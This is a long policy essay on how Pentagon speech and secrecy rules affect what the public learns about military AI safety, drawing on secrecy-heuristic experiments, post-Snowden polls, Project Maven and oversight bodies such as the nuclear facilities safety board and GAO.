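Reporters with free access to the building could stop an official in a corridor and ask whether a claim was right. Friedman found that the escort rule made such conversations difficult or impossible. He relied on statements from journalists and former officials, who knew the work well but mostly had a stake in the outcome or sympathised with the paper. The appeals court's majority did not reject his finding. Congressional staff can face a similar problem. An aide told Breaking Defense that people drafting defence bills sometimes need a fact "within minutes", and that a delay could leave a mistake in the law.

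Serious reporting continued after the reporters left. Newspapers revealed that the military was using Claude in the Iran war and that outdated data led to the strike on the school. Reporters can arrange that sort of story by phone. They are more likely to miss minor corrections that nobody would take a risk to pass on, such as an engineer pointing out that a system described as "autonomous" only sorts pictures.

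The same rules probably make the public rely more on anonymous sources. Officials who need approval to confirm a fault on the record can keep quiet or ask a reporter to withhold their names. Mattis had a point about the drawbacks, since readers cannot judge the motives of someone they cannot identify. The Vincennes leak was accurate about the crew's mistakes but gave an incomplete account of what had gone wrong. But anonymous sources were common long before 2025, and nobody seems to have measured whether reporters now use them more.

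When few people are free to describe how a system performs, the institution's own statistics carry more weight. In its May 2026 announcement about classified networks, the Pentagon cited usage counts as evidence of success, and Warren objected that it cited nothing else. It counted users, prompts and "hundreds of thousands of agents", which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The counts covered five months, which matches the time since the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, in December 2025. If the figures come from that platform, they don't measure use of the classified networks that the announcement was about.

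The numbers are not even strong evidence of popularity. "Tens of millions" of prompts could mean anything from 20 million to 90 million:

20 million ÷ 1.3 million users ÷ 5 months ≈ 3 prompts per user a month

90 million ÷ 1.3 million users ÷ 5 months ≈ 14 prompts per user a month

Many of these people may have tried the tools a few times and stopped. The figures also don't help anyone judge safety. A count of prompts can be used to calculate an error rate, but the Pentagon did not publish the number of errors. Suppose there were 50 million prompts. If one answer in a thousand contained a serious mistake, staff received 50,000 bad answers. If one in fifty did, they received a million. The announcement would have been the same in both cases. The Army's early count of Patriot "intercepts" had a similar weakness.

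Rules on speaking don't fully explain this choice of statistic. A computer counts prompts automatically, while somebody has to check answers to find mistakes. Companies also like to advertise how many people use their products. The Pentagon may have had no error rate to publish, but if its staff did have one, they would have needed approval to mention it.

### The case for one voice

The Vincennes case also supports restricting what officials can say. Crowe's first account was wrong because he repeated the ship's report before anyone had checked the tapes. A rule that made officials wait might have prevented the mistake. If dozens of officers had talked to reporters that day, the public could have heard several contradictory stories, and Iran could have learned how American crews decide when to fire.

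Elected leaders and the people they appoint are entitled to set policy. An officer who loses an argument inside the Pentagon about whether to buy a weapon should not be able to reopen it by lobbying Congress in the department's name. A president also needs frank advice before making a decision, and that is harder to get if the options appear in the newspapers first.

The claim that these rules prevent leaks has less support, partly because someone who wants to pass on a secret can do it more safely from home. The appeals court accepted in April that escorts served "important national security interests", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge* (2026). But Law360's *NEW YORK TIMES COMPANY et al v. DEPARTMENT OF DEFENSE et al* (2026) reports that at a hearing in June the government's lawyer said restricting access had reduced the flow of classified information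 to the press, and that Friedman replied he had seen nothing connecting leaks to free movement in the building.

The argument from civilian control justifies narrower rules than these. Civilian leaders should decide whether an army uses a program that misidentifies one truck in ten, but Congress and the voters need to know the error rate to judge that decision. A rule could leave the decision to the secretary while letting engineers confirm unclassified test results. The September 2025 wording and the memo on Congress do not distinguish between policy decisions and facts such as test results.

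### Evidence on AI safety reporting

None of this shows that the rules changed what the public learns about the safety of military AI. The court's findings concern Pentagon reporting as a whole. To test the narrower claim, a researcher could collect articles about faults in military AI from the two years before October 2025 and the two years after. For each one, they would record whether the information came from a named official, an anonymous source or a document, and how long after the fault the article appeared. They could then compare the results with coverage of Britain's Ministry of Defence, or of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, which the Pentagon's rules do not cover. Records of how many technical briefings on AI Congress received each year would also help.

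Even that study would be hard to interpret. A war began in February 2026, the Anthropic dispute reached the courts, and the military began adopting AI much faster, so the number of articles has probably risen regardless of the rules. The removal of the test reports in July could also have reduced the use of documents. The share of named officials might be a better measure than the total.

The rules may affect debate about AI less than debate about other subjects, because much of the expertise belongs to companies in California. Their employees do not need a Pentagon press pass or an escort to meet a reporter, although their contracts and employers restrict them in other ways. But only military staff see how the tools perform in daily use, and the rules apply directly to them. No one appears to have published a study of either kind of source, so the claim that message control has suppressed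 AI safety findings in particular is plausible but untested.

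## Does secrecy raise or lower trust in military programmes?

Rules about secrecy and speech may also change how much people trust a military programme. Trusting a programme means relying on it without checking it, and a programme is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Israelis took comfort from the Patriot missile system in 1991, although it probably missed nearly every Scud fired at them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be well-placed trust. By that standard, a rule that raised trust in an unreliable targeting program would do harm.

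Most citizens never see a military AI system, so they judge it from the news and from their general opinion of the armed forces. A supplier's engineers understand the technology but may not know how the customer uses it. Soldiers can watch a tool at work, and the risk is often that they trust it too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Allies want a partner to keep the secrets they share, which was part of the Supreme Court's reasoning in the Snepp case, but they also want to be told about faults that could kill their pilots.

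### The secrecy heuristic

People may take secrecy as a sign of quality, using it as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that saves them from working out a hard question. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested this idea in three experiments on foreign policy.

In the first experiment reported in *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), 97 Americans recruited online played a State Department adviser and decided whether to support four foreign politicians. They read one good fact and one bad fact about each. The researchers told some participants that the bad facts had been classified and the good ones were public, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the bad facts were described as classified and 3.01 when the good facts were described that way.

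In the second experiment, 56 students read two real government papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. Only one paper carried a stamp showing that it had been secret. Students rated the quality of the Council's paper 8 out of 11 with the stamp and 6.89 without it. In the third experiment, participants again rated a Council paper more highly when it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when they were based on secret information.

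Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives closer averages for the second experiment, 7.46 for secret papers and 6.93 for public ones. If these figures cover both papers and the two groups of students were equal in size, the State Department's paper must have scored:

With the stamp: 2 × 7.46 − 8.00 = 6.92

Without the stamp: 2 × 6.93 − 6.89 = 6.97

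So the stamp seems not to have helped the State Department's paper. Perhaps secrecy impresses people only when it comes from a body they associate with important secrets. But with about 28 students in each group, the difference between the two papers could easily be due to chance.

Whether the participants made a mistake is also debatable. In a comment on Richey's post, Dick Heuer, a former CIA officer known for his work on analysts' biases, asked for evidence that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper's. Another reader answered that favouring secret information makes sense while the classified label is a good guide to reliability, but not if officials overuse it. Officials do classify a good deal unnecessarily, so the label is probably a worse guide than people assume.

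Travers and his colleagues applied their finding to the debate about NSA surveillance in an article for The New York Times. The laboratory result is hard to extend to that debate, because the participants read the secret information, whereas citizens usually hear only that it exists. Rating a document highly is also different from trusting the agency that wrote it.

Two survey experiments in *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found that messages from unnamed officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named officials, because respondents inferred that the operation was succeeding. Hints may work among experts too. Swedish Defence University's *Secrets confer status online* (2026) describes a study by David Bergman of how people gain status in their group by signalling that they have access to secrets, without revealing any. A former official could win an argument about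 an AI system in the same way, by hinting at test results that others haven't seen.

### When people can see that something is missing

Secrecy that people notice can have the opposite effect. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but some people believe that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident. In 2014 the researchers gave some of 2,524 online participants three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. Others got the same documents with black boxes added over blank space to make it look as if officials had removed text. A control group read old recipes.

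Of those who saw redacted documents, 24% leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 18% of those who saw unredacted copies and 26% of those who read recipes. The redactions cancelled most of the benefit of releasing the documents, but they did not leave people more suspicious than those who read recipes. On the full scale of belief, the redactions had a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations. In a second experiment, participants were told that the government had removed details to protect aviation safety and national security. The redactions still raised suspicion, but this time even people who saw the redacted documents were less suspicious than those who read recipes.

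The Pentagon's AI contracts, which have whole sections blacked out, look much like these documents. Real redactions could have a larger effect, as Nyhan and colleagues expect, because a reader of a real contract can often tell that an important clause is missing.

People also care why officials keep a secret. Respondents in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* generally disliked secret talks, but they were more tolerant if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely, and less tolerant if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Ordinary citizens apparently distinguish, at least roughly, between secrecy that protects a capability and secrecy that protects a reputation.

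They care even more about results. For *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary crisis, such as a revolt against a dictator, in which the US government sent troops or, in some versions, money and weapons. Some read that the government had informed the public, and others that it had kept the operation completely secret. They rated their approval from 1 to 7, and again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

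Before participants knew the outcome, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points, or by about 0.9 points if military experts had agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome. Once participants knew the outcome, the penalty shrank, falling to less than 0.2 points in the first experiment. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points in all three experiments.

Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for openness. The experiments measured approval of an operation rather than trust in the people running it, but they suggest why secret AI programmes could keep public support for a long time. Myrick's participants knew whether the operation had worked. In a secret programme, officials often control that information, so the public may support the programme because of a success that did not happen.

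### Does openness build trust?

Research on government in general finds that openness raises trust only slightly, which suggests that secrecy does not lower it much. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 49 studies and found that transparency raised trust in government on average, with an effect size of 0.13. In *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020), Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin told some Americans about the Freedom of Information Act, and trust in agencies stayed the same or fell slightly. They had expected people to value the right to see records, even if the records disappointed them.

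*Transparency and trust* reports three experiments and concludes that openness is a "hygiene factor". People do not give a government credit for being open, but they can lose trust if they find it less open than they expected. Few of these studies concern weapons or intelligence, where people may expect less openness.

If disclosure does little to raise trust, or lowers it, that is a poor argument for secrecy. Publishing a bad test result should lower trust in the system that failed, because readers then know more about whether to trust it.

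### Opinion after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. The first showed that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate hearing that the agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans.

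*Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013), a Pew Research Center poll of 1,004 adults taken in the first days after the tracking was reported, found that 56% considered it acceptable. Pew then began asking whether people approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data "as part of anti-terrorism efforts". Approval was 48% in mid-June and 50% in July. By January 2014 it had fallen to 40%, according to *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014), a Pew survey of 1,504 adults. The ten-point fall from July is too large to be sampling error.

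Opinion of the NSA itself held steady. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 54% viewed the agency favourably in October 2013 and 51% in January 2015. *Ratings of federal agencies, Congress and the Supreme Court* (Pew Research Center, 2015) reported 52% for the NSA late that year and 63% for the Defense Department. But Pew's series on the NSA starts four months after the first leak, so it would miss an early drop. People also learned of the surveillance and its concealment at the same time, so none of these polls can separate anger at one from anger at the other.

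Officials tried to explain the surveillance by declassifying court opinions, opening a website for them in August 2013, and giving the NSA its first civil liberties and privacy officer in early 2014. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. As with the Patriot missile, the secret evidence turned out to be weak. In October 2013 Alexander conceded under Senate questioning that the domestic phone records had been crucial in only one or two of them. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read the classified files, found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

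President Obama announced changes to the phone records programme in a speech on 17 January 2014, in the middle of Pew's January survey. Approval was the same before and after the speech. This is a weak test of whether explanations raise approval, since half the respondents had heard nothing about the proposals and another 41% had heard only a little.

Later polls suggest that most Americans support the intelligence agencies regardless of how much the agencies explain themselves. Busby and Slick's *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, based on a 2019 survey, found no sign that the agencies had lost support by engaging less with the public. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) reports that support was still strong but increasingly divided along party lines.

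### Project Maven

Technical staff can react more sharply than the public, as Google's did in 2018. In September 2017, the company had joined Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, without announcing it. In an email that the *New York Times* later obtained, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist of Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI in publicity about the contract.

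Google employees found out about the project early in 2018 and argued about it on internal message boards, and the website Gizmodo reported it in March. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Managers replied that the software just flagged images for people to review, and that the contract was worth only $9 million. Leaked emails then showed that executives had hoped for as much as $250 million a year. About a dozen employees resigned.

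On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, while allowing other military work. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, and in 2026 it signed a deal for classified work despite another employee letter.

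Secrecy probably made the dispute worse, because the emails gave staff a reason to doubt what managers told them. But the letter mainly objected to the business of war, and an announcement in 2017 would not have answered that objection. Microsoft, by comparison, said openly in October 2018 that it would keep selling technology to the US military. It won a contract for soldiers' headsets the next month, and some of its staff protested too, but far fewer signed their protest letter and Microsoft kept the contract. The two companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much difference candour made.

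Google's work on Maven used unclassified data, and ordinary employees could read about and discuss it. Staff whose model runs on a classified network might protest less because they know less, or they might trust management less because nobody could disprove rumours to them.

### What surveys ask about military AI

Polls about AI weapons have mostly asked whether people support them. In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, and found that 61% opposed weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz showed that American opposition weakened when a survey described such weapons as more effective or as protecting US troops. That fits Myrick's finding about results.

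In 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, reported a survey experiment in which officers at two American war colleges supported adopting some AI weapons that they did not fully trust. He varied how much human oversight the weapons had and what level of decision they were used for, but not how secret they were.

More recent polls are often about AI in general. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. People could hold that view whether or not they trust the Pentagon. No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have described the same military AI system to some people as secret and to others as public, which would help test whether secrecy itself affects trust.

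### Borrowed trust or prior loyalty?

Two explanations could account for much of this evidence. One is that people assume the best about a secret programme, but when someone exposes it, they trust it less than if officials had been open from the start. The other is that secrecy makes little difference because people mostly follow their existing opinion of the military or the party in power.

The strongest evidence that prior loyalty shapes trust is that Republicans' and Democrats' relative support for surveillance reversed when the presidency changed parties. In January 2006, under a Republican president, 75% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats found the NSA's eavesdropping acceptable. In June 2013, under a Democratic president, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats found its tracking of phone records acceptable. However, the 2006 question described listening to suspects' calls without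 court approval, while the 2013 question described tracking millions of people's calls under secret court orders. Someone who cared mainly about court approval could have changed their answer for reasons unrelated to party.

The experiment on redactions also suggests that prior views matter. Among people who read only recipes, those already inclined to believe in conspiracies scored 0.67 points higher on the six-point scale of belief about Flight 800. Blacking out text in documents added only 0.19 points.

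Pew Research Center (2013) found that 58% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approved of the data collection in June 2013. By the following January, the figures were 46% and 37%. Party loyalty does not explain this fall, because Democrats turned against the programme at least as much as Republicans did, although their own party ran it. We would expect such a fall if secrecy only borrows trust until the programme is exposed, but months of further revelations could have had the same effect on a programme that had never been secret. Prior views probably explain most of the difference in trust between citizens, while exposure explains some of the change over time. The idea that exposure leaves trust lower than early openness would have done is still a guess.

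An experiment could test whether secrecy raises trust at first but lowers it once the secret comes out, or whether loyalty to the president matters more. All participants would read that the army uses a program to propose targets, and all would eventually learn that one proposal in ten is wrong. The first group would learn the error rate at the outset. The other two would first read that the program is secret. Later, the second group would read that a leak had revealed the error rate, and the third that the army had published it. Everyone would rate their trust at the start and the end. If secrecy has the proposed effect, the second group should start with more trust than the first and finish with less, and the third might finish in between. If loyalty matters more, the groups should finish with similar levels of trust, and the large gap should be between the president's supporters and opponents.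 That gap should reverse when the description names a president from the other party.

The sample would have to be much larger than those in the first studies of the secrecy heuristic. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as that of the black boxes, at the usual 5% threshold, each group would need about:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700 people

A hypothetical leak shocks people less than a real one, so pollsters would also need to survey the same people before and after a real leak. Because leaks are unpredictable, this would require asking a fixed panel about particular military AI programmes every year, which would provide the earlier measurement that Pew lacked for the NSA.

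## Which arrangements let safety findings out while keeping secrets?

People have good reason to trust a secret programme only if someone reliable has checked it and can tell them something about the result. The Drell panel did this for nuclear warheads in 1990, but Congress convened it for a single review, sixteen years after Sandia's engineers first proposed a refit. A permanent reviewer could look for faults before they cause a scandal.

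To compare these arrangements, it helps to ask whether the reviewer has access to the secret system and its records, whether the reviewer is independent of the people who run it, whether anyone must publish the findings, and whether anyone must act on them.

Five arrangements already exist. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a small US agency that checks safety at nuclear weapons plants. Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator does similar work from inside the Ministry of Defence. JASON is a group of academics, many of them physicists, who have studied secret problems for the US government since 1960. The other two are GAO audits issued in both a sensitive and a public version, and reports by inspectors general. The last five rows of the table are proposals for AI, so some of their answers depend on how legislators write the rules.

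| Arrangement | Access? | Independent? | Must anyone publish? | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities board | Yes in law, less in practice | Yes, a separate agency | Yes, except classified parts | Energy secretary must answer publicly but may refuse |
| British regulator | Yes | Partly, inside the ministry | No | Yes, it can enforce its findings |
| JASON | Yes, study by study | Mostly, but the customer sets the question | No | No |
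| Two-version audit | Usually | Yes, works for Congress | Usually, after the agency's security review | Agency must respond but may refuse |
| Inspector general | Yes, with exceptions | Partly, the president can dismiss them | Yes, at least in summary | Department must respond but may refuse |
| Declassification review of AI assessments | Yes | No, the agency reviews itself | Yes, whatever passes review | No |
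| Public inventory, classified annex | Committees see the annex | No, the agency writes it | Yes, the public part | No |
| Notifying legislators of a review | Summary, plus questions to reviewers | Yes | Yes, a redacted summary | No |
| Confidential incident reports | Only what staff submit | Yes, if an outside body collects them | Depends on the rules | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | To the model, perhaps not to its military use | Depends on who employs them | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

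### The nuclear facilities board

During the Cold War the US government kept independent inspectors away from its weapons plants to speed up production, and the plants seriously harmed workers and neighbours. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 after revelations of reckless operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). The board can investigate and station inspectors at the plants, but it cannot give orders. In 2020 it had inspectors at five of the ten active sites, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020).

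The board's main power is to make a formal recommendation that the energy secretary has to answer. The U.S. Code (2017) sets the timetable. The board first sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comment. After sending the final version, the board must promptly publish it, leaving out anything classified. The secretary then has 45 days to publish an answer, or up to 90 with an extension. If the secretary rejects the recommendation, and does so again after the board reaffirms it, the secretary must publish the reasons and send them to Congress. If the secretary accepts, the secretary must produce a plan within 90 days and normally carry it out within a year.

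The secretary can therefore reject a recommendation, but has to do so publicly. The Energy Department rejected a 2019 recommendation about buildings in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. A fire there after an earthquake could endanger workers. The board then asked for yearly reports on safety improvements at the buildings, but the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

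The board has also shown that a reviewer can publish findings about nuclear weapons work without revealing how to build a warhead. In October 2025 it finished investigating workers' complaints about quality checks at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The checks cover parts that keep nuclear explosives safe while people work on them. The board identified 19 possible improvements and put a public version of its report online.

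The department has twice tried to narrow the board's access. In May 2018 it issued Order 140.1, which required staff and contractors to clear their communications with the board through headquarters. The order also said the department would not consider safety recommendations that applied to its own employees and contractors, according to Weapons Complex Monitor. The GAO found that the order added restrictions that were not in the law. Congress strengthened the board's rights in December 2019, the department replaced the order in June 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in February 2022. The amended U.S. Code requires both agencies to report to Congress every six months on written requests that were refused.

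In July 2025, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals of access. A year later, the board (2026) listed eight and described its access problems as "the most significant in its history". Officials had stopped the board's staff from listening to a regular call about safety at the weapons sites and started blacking out parts of reports from the Nevada site. The board also could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex. A stray current from a tester could be dangerous when people are working on a nuclear explosive. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported that the board still lacked full access in Nevada.

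Some of the refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026, in which two senior officials told field offices not to share draft rules or internal deliberations and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. The officials had some grounds for this, since the law gives the board no role in the safety of the weapons themselves, and people may discuss a draft less freely if an outside agency is reading it. But the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied that the next sentence of the law entitles it to any weapons information it needs for its work. Congress has also forbidden the board to publish deliberative material, a rule that would be pointless if the board could not see such material.

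Only one of the board's five seats is filled, by Patricia Lee, and President Trump had announced no plans to nominate others, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on the campaign site nuclear-news. Its staff can still inspect plants and ask questions, but last summer the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the Department of Energy on how to review them for sensitive information.

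So the arrangement that did best on the four questions is now much less effective, although Congress has not weakened the law. The board's legal duty to report refusals to Congress still works, and it is the reason the public knows about the eight refusals. Any new reviewer for military AI should have the same duty, because a reviewer who loses access may otherwise say nothing, and outsiders could wrongly assume that the reviewer had found no problems.

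### Reviewers who don't control publication

Britain's regulator for military nuclear work can issue enforcement notices, which the American board cannot, but it has less control over whether its findings are published. It oversees naval reactors and nuclear weapons work, parts of which fall outside the civilian regulator's powers. It belongs to the Ministry of Defence but is separate from the people who run the submarines and warheads. For about a decade the ministry released the regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear staff. In 2017 the ministry began to withhold them, citing national security.

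A foreign navy might be interested in a staff shortage because it could affect how many submarines can go to sea. But Parliament needs to know about the shortage to decide whether to pay for more training, and the ministry had published similar warnings for years without any obvious harm. The regulator may still be getting faults fixed, but the public and most members of Parliament can't tell.

JASON's members have clearances but normally work at universities, so their careers don't depend on the Pentagon. The agency that pays for a study picks the question and decides whether to release the answer, and agencies have sometimes released inconvenient ones. In 2006 JASON reviewed research on how plutonium ages and found that the cores of most US warhead types would last at least a century, up from earlier estimates of 45 to 60 years. The finding weakened the case for a large factory to make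 replacement cores, but the government published a summary. In January 2017 JASON also warned the Pentagon, in a public report, that the methods behind modern AI were weak on reliability and accountability.

But a customer can stop asking for advice. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON, saying this made economic sense, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency stepped in as a sponsor. The armed services also have their own advisory boards and choose the members. The Department of the Air Force appointed 14 people to its board in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). Such advisers can be very good at finding faults, but they are a poor source of public information because nothing obliges their customer to publish bad news.

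### Audits in two versions

The GAO can write one version of an audit for officials and legislators who may see sensitive details, and another for everybody else. In September 2025 it issued a sensitive report on how the Navy tests new ships. The public version, GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), appeared on 15 January. The exact September date isn't public, so the delay was:

From 1 September: 136 days

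From 30 September: 107 days

That is between three and a half and four and a half months. A government shutdown took up 43 of those days, so the usual delay may be shorter.

Readers of the public version still learned that the Navy had no clear plan to replace the ageing remote-controlled ship it uses to test whether other ships can defend themselves against missiles. They could also see that the Navy rejected a recommendation to consistently include fleet representatives in test planning, partly accepted one to decide how it would keep the test ship's capability, and accepted a third to plan its investment in digital testing tools.

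Two-version audits are weakest at the review before publication, because the audited agency helps decide what is sensitive. The Pentagon used this power in July 2026 to block the GAO's report on the F-35. These audits would be more dependable if the agency had to justify each deletion to someone else, such as the congressional committee that asked for the audit.

Inspectors general are closer to the work and can usually see the same records as the officials they audit. By law they report to Congress every six months. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), for example, covers October 2025 to March 2026. Inspectors general can also publish reviews of military AI programs, as the Pentagon's did in 2022 with an evaluation of how officials had managed the contracts for Project Maven. That evaluation did not measure how often the software was wrong.

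The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain matters, including sensitive operational plans and intelligence, though Congress must then be told. Presidents can dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did in January 2025. Whistleblowers often take their complaints to these offices, so if the offices lose their independence, both whistleblower reports and audits can be cut off.

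### Proposals for AI

In 2024, before President Biden issued his memorandum on AI in national security, an article on the legal website Just Security proposed requiring agencies to review their impact assessments, studies of how well systems work, and legal memos for declassification, and to publish whatever they safely could. If redactions made a document unreadable, the agency would write an unclassified summary. Each agency would also publish a yearly report that included error rates.

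The secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance offers a good precedent. Officials have to review its important opinions for declassification, and the published versions have described specific breaches of the rules. But judges write those opinions, whereas an agency would write its own AI assessments, and a declassification review can't reveal faults the agency leaves out. The article mentions that an FBI privacy assessment of a system for sorting tips left out the system's use of AI.

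A public inventory would at least show which systems exist. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, suggest publishing unclassified summaries of the US military's secret AI inventories. An agency could put sensitive entries in a classified annex for the defence committees. It might be tempted to move awkward entries there too, so somebody outside the agency would need to compare the annex with the public inventory.

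*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify legislators that they have reviewed offensive cyber weapons that can act without a person approving each attack and might affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon, a government would tell an oversight committee that it had established who was responsible and had weighed the likely harm against the military purpose. It would also describe the targets and foreseeable damage, but would not hand over the underlying evidence.

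A form confirming that a review took place is easy to fill in, so the committee could also question the reviewers in private. The theory is that people find it harder to keep a false account consistent in person than on paper, but Malik and colleagues know of no direct test of this in secret oversight.

They also admit a larger problem, which is that the duty to notify starts only when the government determines who in the chain of command was responsible. Since "an executive can decline to make that determination at all", a government could avoid ever notifying anyone. They propose starting the duty at authorisation instead, which has to happen before the weapon is used. This is a clear improvement, although officials could still argue that a particular weapon doesn't qualify.

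Most committees could not lawfully receive the notice. Malik and colleagues examined six oversight bodies and concluded that only the US congressional intelligence committees might be able to, and only for operations run under intelligence law. The laws that give the British, French and Australian committees access to secrets also keep them out of current operations, with a narrow exception in Britain. Operations run by the US military fall under different rules. The Pentagon has 48 hours to notify Congress of a mission to kill or capture a particular person, but it reports cyber operations in a briefing every three months. Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's approach, in which a minister can postpone the review of a current operation but must give reasons and let the review go ahead afterwards.

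Confidential incident reporting, as in aviation, would let officers describe near misses to an outside office with cleared staff. The office would remove names and places and publish any pattern it found. These reports could reveal a new type of mistake early, but they could not be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody would know how many mistakes went unreported or unnoticed.

Governments could also put evaluators inside AI companies, as the nuclear board puts inspectors in weapons plants. The evaluators could watch a model in training and test it before delivery. But plant inspectors work where the danger is, while an evaluator at Anthropic, like the company itself, could not have read the Pentagon's prompts. For military AI, placing evaluators with the units that use the tools would probably be more useful. Evaluators would also need a legal right to publish, because a company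 can call test results trade secrets even when the government does not object to their release.

### Using AI to classify

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for classifying information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the trial will start small within six months, using an Air Force system called ACME. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the Pentagon's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which only specially authorised officials have made until now. Feinberg wrote in his memo that current procedures lead to wrong markings, delay the release of information and erode public trust. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

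The trial could help the public because a computer can read old test reports much faster than the few reviewers available, and it could record every decision. The government might then count unnecessary classifications, which the head of the Information Security Oversight Office says it can't do now.

ACME could also mark documents too high or too low. Gelbard and Hamilton, in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, tested several programs on declassified government papers in 2025. The best one recognised just over 70% of the Top Secret documents, so it would mark nearly 300 of every 1,000 too low. The study used little training data, and some of the original human markings may have been wrong, so ACME could do much better. But even a small error rate would produce many wrong markings across millions of pages.

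Engineers can reduce leaks by making a program choose the higher marking in doubtful cases. That would increase overclassification, and under the presidential order officials are supposed to choose the lower marking when in doubt. If officials have usually marked failed tests Secret and released successful ones, a program that learns from their decisions could also do the same. And if every office relies on the same reference, one bad rule will affect all of them.

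Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that most information probably isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. But he warned that faster release could let an adversary piece together a secret from harmless fragments, or obtain it from an ally with weak security. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory working on declassification tools for the government, said technology could help human reviewers but "will never supplant" them (ARLIS 2024). The Pentagon has not said how much of ACME's work a person will check.

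### One error rate, two routes

Suppose a targeting tool mistakes civilian trucks for missile launchers 2% of the time in tests. On 1 March the army moves it to a region with different trucks and terrain, and the error rate rises to 10%. These numbers are invented, but real systems have done worse. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. An Air Force program recognised only 25% of missile threats when tested on footage from an unfamiliar angle.

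First, imagine an AI safety board with the nuclear board's legal powers, full membership and good access. Assume its staff notice the errors in the logs and need two months to investigate:

1 May: the board sends the defense secretary a draft recommendation

31 May: it sends the final version, and publishes it the next day

16 July: the secretary's public answer is due, or 30 August with an extension

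The public would learn about the problem three months after the move. The board would probably have to leave out the region and the 10% figure, since an enemy could use them to decide where to hide launchers among trucks. But the board could still say that the tool makes many more mistakes in unfamiliar places, and that the army should test it again before each move. By the end of August, the public would also know whether the secretary agreed.

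Now suppose that legislators ask the GAO for an audit on the day of the move, and the audit takes a year. They would receive the sensitive version the following March. If the public version then took as long to follow as the one on Navy ships did, it would appear between mid-June and mid-July, more than fifteen months after the move. The public version might explain more, such as whether the army had any rule about retesting and who had ignored it. But the army could have replaced the tool by then. Legislators would also have to know enough to ask for the audit, which is unlikely if the tool itself is secret.

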